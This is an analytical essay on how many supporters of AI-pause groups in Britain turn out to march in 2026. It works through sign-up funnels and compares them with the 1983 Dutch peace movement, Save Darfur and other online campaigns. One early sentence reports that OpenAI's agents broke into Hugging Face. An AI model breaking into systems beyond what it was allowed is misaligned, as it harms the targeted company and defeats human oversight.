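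The "tens of thousands" almost certainly did not sign up to volunteer. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 per week after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. srednja.hr attributes the increase to PauseAI Global, whose federation covers 17 countries. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if all 681 volunteers had been British, they would have made up only 3.4% of that number. The worldwide figure may leave out sign-ups on PauseAI UK's own volunteer platform, but 20,000 new volunteers would be 200 times the number PauseAI UK could count on in the spring.

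Most of these people therefore probably joined a mailing list or signed a petition, which takes about a minute. Foot may also have passed on a worldwide total or a generous guess. Signing up for a march is a more definite commitment. Pull the Plug's form for its December march, for example, gives a date, time and starting point, so anyone who fills it in has said they plan to come.

People on a mailing list count as reached in the funnel, because PauseAI UK can invite them to march but doesn't yet know whether they want to.

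### From the new names to the next marches

About a week after Coxon's resignation, PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday, September 15, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday the 16th. There seems to be no published count of the crowd. If 1% of 20,000 new supporters had come, those 200 people would have matched the number of pause supporters at the February march.

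Even a good count would be weak evidence of how many people were willing to protest, because the protest was hard to attend. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes it as an "emergency protest" that a volunteer helped organize after Coxon quit. People had a few days' notice at most and had to come on a working day. Someone who had joined the mailing list that Sunday might not have received an invitation by Tuesday.

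The November march is a better test because it took place on a Saturday and ten weeks after the warning. Estimates of the crowd range from 300 to 1,000. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* ("Young people march in London to demand a pause on AI") gives nearly 1,000 without naming a source. It may repeat the report in Подмосковье сегодня, which gives a TASS correspondent's estimate and also describes a mostly young crowd.

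In February there was roughly one sign-up for each pause supporter on the march. For each marcher in November, between 20 and 167 new names had been added in September. The difference is not good evidence of a collapse in turnout, because the people who signed up in February had said they were coming and those who added their names in September probably had not.

A better comparison is to count the whole increase in marchers since February, from about 200 pause supporters to between 300 and 1,000, as September sign-ups. If the February marchers came back, this gives the largest share of the sign-ups that could have marched.

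| New names in September | 100 extra marchers | 300 extra marchers | 800 extra marchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Between 96% and 99.8% of the new supporters stayed away, though they had cared enough to give their names and were presumably easy to contact. At the low end of turnout, about one in 500 marched. If two thirds of those who intended to march did so, about one in 330 intended to, which is close to the rate at which unwillingness and lack of an invitation would be equally large losses in the February funnel. At the high end, one in 25 marched, and the movement's larger problem would still be that it can contact so few sympathizers.

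### What the surge suggests about each step

Growing sympathy can't explain most of the surge. Weekly volunteer sign-ups rose from about 50 before the Hugging Face incident to 681, nearly a fourteenfold increase. If 40% of adults already wanted a pause, the number of sympathizers could have grown by a factor of only 2.5 even if every adult had come to agree. Most of the new volunteers must have already sympathized or been close to it, and something else led them to sign up.

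The news could have led people to join by making them aware of PauseAI, by making the danger feel closer, or both. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked and that "huge numbers" of people were joining for the first time. He was describing a change in motivation, but PauseAI was also in the news far more than usual, so some people may have joined because they had just heard of it. Both changes came in the same week, so we can't tell from the sign-ups how much each contributed.

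The November march provides a little more evidence. If invitations had reached 40,000 sympathizers by February, and the same 40,000 plus everyone who signed up in September by November, reach would have risen to between 60,000 and 90,000. With no change in willingness or attendance, the number of pause supporters marching would have grown from 200 to between 300 and 450. A crowd of 300 could therefore be explained by wider reach alone. A crowd of 1,000 would mean that invited people were two to three times as likely to march as in February.

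This is another reason to get a proper count of the November march. A turnout near 1,000, rather than 300, would suggest that the crisis made supporters more willing to act and didn't just lengthen the mailing list. The flat turnout in San Francisco slightly favors the mailing-list explanation. However, different groups organized the two cities' protests, and Californians joining a British mailing list wouldn't increase turnout in San Francisco.

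Asking people in person may also have become easier. Miller told the Guardian, in a report carried by Formosa Deportiva, that handing out leaflets in Brixton was "the easiest flyering we've ever done", with people coming up to talk every few minutes. If that means one person every three minutes, a volunteer talks to 20 people an hour. A hundred volunteers who each spent two hours at a station would talk to 4,000 people, twice as many as they would reach by each asking 20 acquaintances. To talk to 71,000 people, each volunteer would need about 35 hours, which is a lot but isn't impossible over a few months.

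The surge is least informative about the attendance step, because PauseAI UK hasn't published the number of sign-ups for the November march. Some supporters probably dropped out, since 74 days passed between Coxon's resignation and the march.

### Are the new supporters less committed?

People who sign up in a week of frightening headlines may care less than people who joined when hardly anyone was talking about the issue. Anyone who found PauseAI in 2024 probably went looking for it, while in September 2026 a person could join after reading one article. If the newer members do care less, few of them would march however many invitations they received, and organizers who expected turnout to grow in proportion to the mailing list would overestimate the crowd.

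This is probably true on average, but the surge could still have helped the movement. A group with 500 existing supporters, 40% of whom march when asked, gets 200 marchers. If 20,000 people then join its mailing list and only 1% of them march, the group gets another 200 and its crowd doubles. Yet the share of its supporters who march falls from 40% to about 2%. Nobody became less willing to march, but a reporter who divided the crowd by the mailing list could conclude that the movement's supporters were losing interest.

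Press profiles can make it seem common for people to move from concern to activism, because newspapers like to interview people who have changed their lives. Huck profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree on hold to work against AI extinction. The Guardian follows Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after the summer's news. She had never taken direct action, but was soon filming two others as they unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner. Her case shows that a newcomer can pass through every step in a few weeks, but not how often that happens. Pull the Plug also campaigns for more democratic control of AI rather than for a pause.

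Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, says in the same report that many existing volunteers suddenly decided to give the cause much more of their time. If he is right, part of the growth in November came from people who had been on the list for months, and the September sign-ups would account for even fewer marchers than the table of extra marchers implies. PauseAI UK could check this by looking up when each person who signed up for the November march first joined its list.

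Some supporters who never march still do useful work. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity now fighting data centers, told the Guardian that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000. According to its director, they study the cooling systems of data centers and file freedom of information requests. Counting only marchers would treat these people as lost, although they may have worked on the campaign for far longer than an afternoon. PauseAI UK also wants volunteers to write to their members of Parliament, which they can do from anywhere in the country.

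A low average can also hide large differences between groups. For example, if three quarters of the marchers in November were under 35, compared with a quarter of British adults, then a young adult was nine times as likely to march as an older one. These shares are hypothetical, because the reports give no figures, only that most of the crowd was young. Young people may be more frightened of extinction, as Miller's conversations in Brixton suggest, or they may have more friends who go to protests. It would help PauseAI UK to know which, because an older sympathizer whom nobody has invited to a protest is a much better prospect than one who has already said no.

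### Next to the Dutch peace movement

The 1983 Dutch demonstration against cruise missiles lost most of its potential marchers in the same part of the funnel, but a much larger share of them marched. About one in 18 Dutch opponents of the missiles took part. In Britain, about one in 110,000 sympathizers marched for an AI pause in February, and about one in 22,000 did in November if 1,000 people marched.

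| | Netherlands, 1983 | Britain, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers, share of population | 74% | 40% |
| Marchers, share of sympathizers | 5.4% | 0.0009% |
| Marchers, share of population | 4% | 0.0004% |

As a share of the population, the Dutch crowd was about 11,000 times larger than the British one. Greater sympathy among the Dutch accounts for a factor of about 1.9. Better attendance can account for a factor of 1.5 at most, because about two thirds of the British sign-ups came. That leaves a factor of at least about 3,900 for differences in how many sympathizers were invited and how many of those were willing to go.

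In the Dutch case, the rates of invitation, willingness and attendance multiplied to 5.4%. No rate can exceed 100%, so each was at least 5.4%. If British sympathizers were willing at that minimum rate, the 227 sign-ups would have come from only about 4,200 people reached, and invitation would account for two thirds of the total loss in Britain. This is the best argument that the movement loses most people by not asking them, but it assumes that people who sympathize with a pause in 2026 feel roughly as Dutch opponents of the missiles did in 1983.

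There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with the Dutch movement. That movement was near its peak, when a supporter was much more likely to know other people who were going to the protest. Dutch opponents also had a specific decision to resist, while a pause on AI needs an agreement between governments that have barely started talking about it. A count of invitations from an early Dutch protest, with a few hundred marchers, would be a much better comparison.

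Researchers could not repeat the Dutch survey in Britain now. Klandermans and Oegema found marchers in an ordinary local sample because about one person in 25 had marched in The Hague. With 200 pause supporters among 55 million adults, a pollster would have to interview about 275,000 people to expect to find one.

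## How does the ratio of online followers to marchers compare with other causes?

The AI pause groups probably have more than ten online supporters for every marcher. The largest protest movements of recent years had a much lower ratio, and some almost certainly had more marchers than online followers. Smaller movements such as Extinction Rebellion UK may have a ratio similar to that of the pause groups, but follower counts are too crude to confirm this.

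A group's follower-to-marcher ratio is the number of its online followers on a given date divided by the number of people at its street protest near that date. A high ratio can mean that the group's followers won't march or that the group is unusually good at attracting followers, and the ratio alone isn't enough to determine which.

### How far the raw ratio can mislead

Over the years, an account gains followers from all over the world and loses few of them, while a march takes place in one city on one afternoon. Someone who follows a group on three platforms counts three times, and some followers are bots, reporters or opponents. Many marchers follow no campaign group.

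If a hypothetical British group has 20,000 followers across its accounts and 150 people march for it in London, the raw ratio is about 133 followers per marcher.

| Correction | People left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 133 |
| 30% of the followers are duplicates | 14,000 | 93 |
| A tenth of the rest are bots or opponents | 12,600 | 84 |
| Two in five of the rest live in Britain | 5,040 | 34 |
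| A third of those can easily get to London | 1,680 | 11 |

The corrections shrink the ratio by a factor of 12, and outsiders can't check any of them. A group whose followers mostly live in one city would need much smaller corrections. Two causes could therefore have raw ratios that differ tenfold even if the same share of their reachable followers marched, so only differences well above tenfold deserve much attention.

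Matching follower counts to march dates is also hard. Platforms show an account's current count, and the pause groups don't seem to have published their counts from the day of each march.

### The AI pause groups

Most of the usable figures for the pause groups count people who joined or signed something, and these people are presumably fewer and more committed than the groups' followers. PauseAI lists more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server among its achievements, but gives no date for the figure.

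The ratio depends heavily on when the server had 2,000 members, and that date is missing. If it already had that many in May 2024, when about 20 people protested in London, there were about 100 members for every protester. Dividing the same 2,000 by the 150 to 200 pause supporters who marched there in February 2026 gives 10 to 13 members per marcher. PauseAI almost certainly has more followers on social media than members on its chat server, so the ratio of online followers to marchers in February was probably higher.

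Online attention to Pull the Plug has far exceeded its membership. In September 2026, one of its members gave a speech from a chair at an AI conference in London, and a clip of it drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva. That is roughly 510 likes for each of the group's 300 or so members, and about 1,000 for each of the 150 or so people it brought to the February march. But a like is a much weaker sign of support than following an account. Many people who liked the clip may never have learned the group's name, and the speaker was attacking the men who run AI companies, not inviting anyone to a march.

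| Group | Online figure | People at a protest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | more than 2,000 Discord members, undated | about 20, London, May 2024 | about 100 |
| PauseAI | the same | 150–200, London, February 2026 | 10–13 |
| PauseAI UK | 20,000–50,000 names added in September 2026 | 300–1,000, London, November 2026 | 20–167 |
| Pull the Plug | 153,000 likes for one clip, September 2026 | about 150, London, February 2026 | about 1,000 |

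The table has no row for PauseAI US because the group doesn't seem to have published either number. It says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, but another organization, Stop the AI Race, called the large San Francisco marches.

The rows measure different things, so the ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean that Pull the Plug's supporters are less willing to march than PauseAI's. The ratio rises from membership to mailing lists to likes, and each of these takes less effort than the one before.

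### Extinction Rebellion, Fridays for Future and No Kings

Follower counts for larger movements are also undated, so the table instead shows how many followers each movement would have needed to match PauseAI's February ratio of about ten followers per marcher. The crowd figures come from the organizers.

| Protest | People on the streets | Followers needed for a ratio of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion UK, London, April 22, 2023 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
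| Fridays for Future, Germany, September 20, 2019 | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| No Kings, United States, June 14, 2025 | 5 million | 50 million |
| No Kings, United States, October 18, 2025 | 7 million | 70 million |

Fridays for Future is the school strike movement that Greta Thunberg started, and No Kings is a series of protests against Donald Trump's presidency. Organizers claimed an even larger crowd for the third No Kings protest, in March 2026.

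Fourteen million is about one in six people living in Germany, and the German branch of Fridays for Future has never had nearly that many followers. Organizers do exaggerate turnout; they counted 270,000 people in Berlin that day, while the police counted about 100,000. But even if they overstated the national figure threefold, the branch would still have needed nearly five million followers. The faults in the ratio therefore cannot explain the difference between Fridays for Future and PauseAI.

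The same is true of No Kings, although its followers are harder to count. About 200 organizations backed the June protests, and famous politicians promoted them. Together, their accounts might have 50 million followers. But a fair comparison would then also include the followers of every celebrity who has called for limits on AI, which would greatly raise PauseAI's ratio.

Extinction Rebellion UK, by contrast, could plausibly have 600,000 followers across several platforms, since it is a well-known national group. Its ratio could therefore be about the same as PauseAI's, or a few times higher or lower. Its crowd was at least 300 times the number of pause supporters in February, but that could simply mean it had a much larger audience.

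No Kings also had an advantage unrelated to followers, because people could protest in about 2,100 places in June 2025. The average crowd was roughly 2,400, only eight times the size of the whole London march of February 2026. Most of the difference between London's 300 marchers and No Kings' five million comes from the number of places, each of which needed someone to organize a protest. A PauseAI follower in Leeds had to travel to London, while an American who disliked Trump could usually protest near home.

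### Save Darfur on Facebook

Researchers know far more about the members of one Facebook campaign, the Save Darfur "Cause", than about the followers of any protest group. The campaign opposed the mass killing in the Darfur region of Sudan. Between May 2007 and January 2010, 1,174,612 people joined it through an application that also let them donate and invite friends. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) analyzed complete records of who joined, who recruited whom, and who donated.

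The main rates cover only the 1,085,463 members who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone counted had time to act. Of these, 99.76% never donated and 72.19% never recruited anyone. All members, including those who joined later, gave a total of $90,776, an average of less than eight cents per member.

Donors on Facebook gave an average of $29, about as much as people give by mail. But appeals by mail usually get a donation from 2% to 8% of recipients, 8 to 33 times the rate on Facebook. The Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by mail in the 2008 fiscal year.

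That comparison is somewhat unfair to Facebook, because charities choose whom to write to, often past donors, while anyone could join the Cause with a click. It still shows that joining was a weak sign of willingness to give.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". The donation figures support this better than the recruitment figures do. About 28% of members recruited at least one other person, and the records probably leave out members who invited friends but got no response. For every member who joined independently, the Cause had 5.2 members in total. In the earlier example of a chain of requests to join a march, the later rounds added only a third. Invitations can evidently spread very well online if accepting them takes one click.

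The recruiting was extremely uneven. One member recruited 1,196 people. If the most influential 1% of members had never joined, and neither had anyone who came in through them, the group would have had 63% fewer members and 47% less money.

### Who did more than join

People who joined Save Darfur on their own did more than those who were recruited. Their odds of donating were 3.6 times as high, though their odds of recruiting others were only 11% higher. Lewis and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the finding that a request is the strongest predictor of protesting. Most people joined because somebody asked them, and the minority who joined unasked were unusually keen to begin with.

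A recruit's odds of donating were also about seven times as high if the recruiter had donated. With each additional person a recruiter brought in, the odds that any one of those recruits would donate fell by 0.5%, or about 40% over 100 recruits. Invitations sent later in a recruiter's membership worked better, possibly because the recruiter had thought about whom to ask. For a pause group, this suggests that a volunteer who has marched and picks out five friends will do better per invitation than one who sends the same link to everyone she knows. It doesn't prove this, because people who donate also tend to have generous friends.

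Lewis and colleagues suspect that members left donating to others. The page showed how many people had joined, and someone who sees a million fellow members can easily assume that the campaign has enough money. The students in Hong Kong who became less likely to march when they expected a bigger turnout may have reasoned similarly. Or most members may never have cared much. The records contain no ages, locations or opinions, so we can't use them to distinguish between these explanations.

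They also can't show whether members did anything outside the application, such as writing to politicians or going to rallies. The study covers one campaign on one platform, at a time when joining such groups was still a novelty. Its strength is that Lewis and colleagues didn't pick a success story, whereas most earlier studies of online activism had.

### Kony 2012 and Storm Area 51

In March 2012, the American charity Invisible Children released *Kony 2012*, a half-hour film about Joseph Kony, a Ugandan warlord whose forces abducted children. The film had about 100 million views within a week. The charity asked viewers to cover their cities with posters on the night of April 20, in an event called Cover the Night. According to press reports at the time, more than 21,000 people in Vancouver said on Facebook that they would take part, and 17 turned up.

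That is about one in 1,200. Some of the loss was probably erosion, since more than six weeks passed between the film and the event. In that time, critics accused the charity of oversimplifying the conflict, and the film's director had a public breakdown. The count may also be too low, because people could put up posters in their own neighborhoods without meeting anyone. Even if 20 times as many people did that as were counted, fewer than 2% of those who had promised to take part would have done so.

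In June 2019, a joke Facebook event called Storm Area 51 invited people to run into a secret air force base in Nevada all at once to look for aliens. More than two million people clicked "going". On September 20, about 150 people went to the gates, and perhaps 1,500 attended festivals nearby. The rest had clicked "going" to share a joke with their friends, so their absence doesn't show apathy.

| Case | Easy act online | Harder act | Share who did the harder act |
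|---|---|---|---|
| Save Darfur | joined the Cause | donated | 0.24% |
| Cover the Night, Vancouver | said they would take part | turned up | 0.08% |
| Storm Area 51 | clicked "going" | went to the gates | under 0.01% |
| PauseAI UK, September 2026 | gave their name | marched in November | 0.2–4% at most |

The pause movement's new supporters don't look unusually passive next to supporters of other causes. The comparison is rough because giving money is easier than marching for some people and harder for others, and because the PauseAI UK figure is an upper limit based on uncertain counts.

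A stronger contrast is with the London AI marches, where roughly half to three quarters of the people who signed up online seem to have come. The Vancouver users had also said they would attend a particular event on a particular date. But a Facebook event appears in friends' feeds, so people could join it in passing, partly to show where they stood. Someone who fills in a small group's form has usually gone looking for it, and few of their friends will know. Sign-ups therefore help forecast turnout only if we know how people came across the form.

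### Do small acts online lead to larger ones?

Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) tested this question in *The Nature of Slacktivism*. "Slacktivism" is a mocking word for support that takes little effort, such as sharing a post. They expected the effect of a small first act to depend on whether it was public or private. Someone who has shown support in public has already made a good impression and may feel less need to do more. Private support earns no such credit, but it may lead people to see the cause as matching their values and want to act consistently.

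In one experiment, researchers gave people a poppy, the symbol of remembrance for war veterans. Some wore it publicly, while others received it in an envelope. When a second person asked for a donation to veterans, those given the envelope gave more than those wearing the poppy. The wearers did not give clearly more than people who had received no poppy. Experiments with other acts, such as joining a group or signing a petition, produced the same pattern. The difference faded among people who already felt strongly connected to the cause, and when the researchers drew attention to the match between the cause and people's values.

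These experiments tested acts much smaller than a march. The second request also came soon after the first, so they are weak evidence of how someone who signs a petition in October will respond to an email about a demonstration in February. They are mainly useful for showing that the same click can make further action more or less likely, depending on who sees it.

Surveys look more encouraging. Shelley Boulianne's *Social Media Use and Participation* (2015) combined 36 studies of the relationship between social media use and participation in civic or political life. More than 80% of the estimates were positive, but only about half were statistically significant. Studies that followed the same people over time were less likely to find a clear positive relationship than one-time surveys, as we would expect if many people who use social media for politics were already active. Her later review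 of more than 300 studies, *Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation* (2020), found that the relationship had become stronger over the years.

Boulianne's results and the Save Darfur figures are compatible. Suppose 2% of people who follow political accounts go to a protest in a given year, compared with 1% of everyone else. A survey would show that followers are twice as likely to protest, even though 98% of them would not have gone to one. Based on both sets of findings, an organizer would do better to invite followers than strangers, but would need a great many of them.

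A small online act probably leads some people to a larger one, especially if the first is private and a specific request follows soon after. The evidence doesn't support counting followers as future marchers, or claiming that online support generally uses up people's willingness to act.

### What AI petitions have led to

The first big AI petition had almost no effect on protest turnout. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and about 30,000 people eventually signed it. That May, two or three people protested outside Sam Altman's talk in London. PauseAI was only just starting, so almost nobody could have invited the signers to a protest.

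In October 2025, the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. The statement is much closer to the pause groups' demand than a poll question about the pace of AI, and signers had to act on their opinion, even if signing took only a minute.

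Before the internet, the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles collected about seven signatures for each person who marched in The Hague. The two pause marches of November 2026, in London and San Francisco, drew about 1,150 people in total by the most generous estimates, which makes at least 87 signatures for each marcher. That is at least 12 times the Dutch ratio, but the gap is probably narrower than it looks because a signer in Brazil could hardly have come to London.

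Dutch signers and marchers often dealt with the same local peace groups, which explains the difference better than laziness does. The volunteer who collected a signature could also invite the signer to the next demonstration. The Future of Life Institute collects signatures online and doesn't run local groups, so a signer is invited to march only if the institute invites her or she finds a protest group herself.

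Even a protest group can't always contact the people who have signed up. Pull the Plug's form for its December march requires a name, an email address and consent to store them, but has a separate box for agreeing to hear from the group again. If half the marchers decline, the organizers will have to reach them some other way about the next march.

The ratio of signers to marchers is useless for judging petitions that aim for a few signatures from the right people. PauseAI UK published a letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by 63 British politicians, and according to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, several of the signers in Parliament later spoke in a debate on AI safety that the group had helped to organize. Signing does seem to have preceded a larger act in this case, although the politicians who signed were probably the ones most likely to speak anyway. Da Rui and Fournes report that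 152 professors signed a statement from PauseAI's German chapter urging the government to support limits on AI.

### The email tool

Activoice, PauseAI's email tool, comes closest to the kind of private act that did best in the experiments, because only the politician's office sees the message. In France, supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails during a campaign about AI and jobs, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI France has just over 100 paying members, and each chapter keeps a list of politicians to contact, so 1,000 emails could have come from 100 people who each wrote to ten politicians or from 1,000 people who each wrote once, most of them not paying members.

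Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians judge mass messages by the number of people who cared enough to work out whom to write to and what to say. But a tool that does this in a minute removes much of the evidence that the sender cared. Staff who receive 500 similar emails in one morning may well guess how they were written. The emails could still be worth sending, because politicians hear so little about AI from voters that even a modest number might stand out. But they are little better than a petition as evidence that people are willing to march.

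PauseAI US reports that its supporters have made more than 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers and that it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers, or one meeting for about every 26 messages. Save Darfur had one donor for more than 400 members. This comparison slightly favors PauseAI US, since its staff may have attended many of the meetings and a few people may have sent many of the messages. But the group trains volunteers to meet lawmakers in person, so people who have sent an email have an obvious next step. Even if 5,000 different people sent the messages, only about one in 18,000 American sympathizers would have written or called, based on the middle estimate of over 90 million.

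A pause group could test fairly cheaply whether the tool produces marchers. After people send an email, the tool could show a random half of them an invitation to the next march and the other half a button for sharing the campaign with friends. If the first group signed up for the march much more often, organizers would know they had been wasting the moment when supporters were most willing to do more.

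### Filling streets without followers

The 1983 peace demonstration in The Hague had no online followers. Churches, trade unions and political parties supported the Dutch peace movement, and its best-known organization was a council of churches. People could hear about the demonstration at church, from colleagues or at party meetings.

Organizations like these can invite all their members, give them people to march with and pay for coaches. This doesn't increase a campaign's follower count, so a movement backed by large organizations will have a low ratio even if its online presence is poor. No Kings had both a strong online presence and the backing of large organizations, including several unions.

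The pause groups have mostly had to find marchers one by one. According to PauseAI, the partners that joined PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug in February included Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Extinction Rebellion UK names Mad Youth Organise as another. These campaign groups don't have large dues-paying memberships to draw on. They would also add fewer new people than their follower totals suggest if some of their followers already follow PauseAI.

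Pull the Plug seems to want a different kind of crowd. Its December form invites marchers to name their organization and choose a bloc, such as trade union, student, climate or anti-racist. Someone who ticks "trade union" may be the first contact with a branch that could bring 30 people next time. A drawback of this approach is that people worried about extinction have no bloc of their own and would have to tick "other".

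Extinction Rebellion UK's account of the February march quotes the Together Alliance, whose members represent more than seven million people. If an alliance of that size backed a march and one in 1,000 of the people it represented came, the crowd would be 7,000. If 1% of a mailing list marched, PauseAI UK would need 700,000 names on it to get the same crowd, at least 14 times as many as it gained in September 2026. The one in 1,000 rate is a guess, and an alliance that agreed to back a march about AI would surely want a say in what the march demanded.
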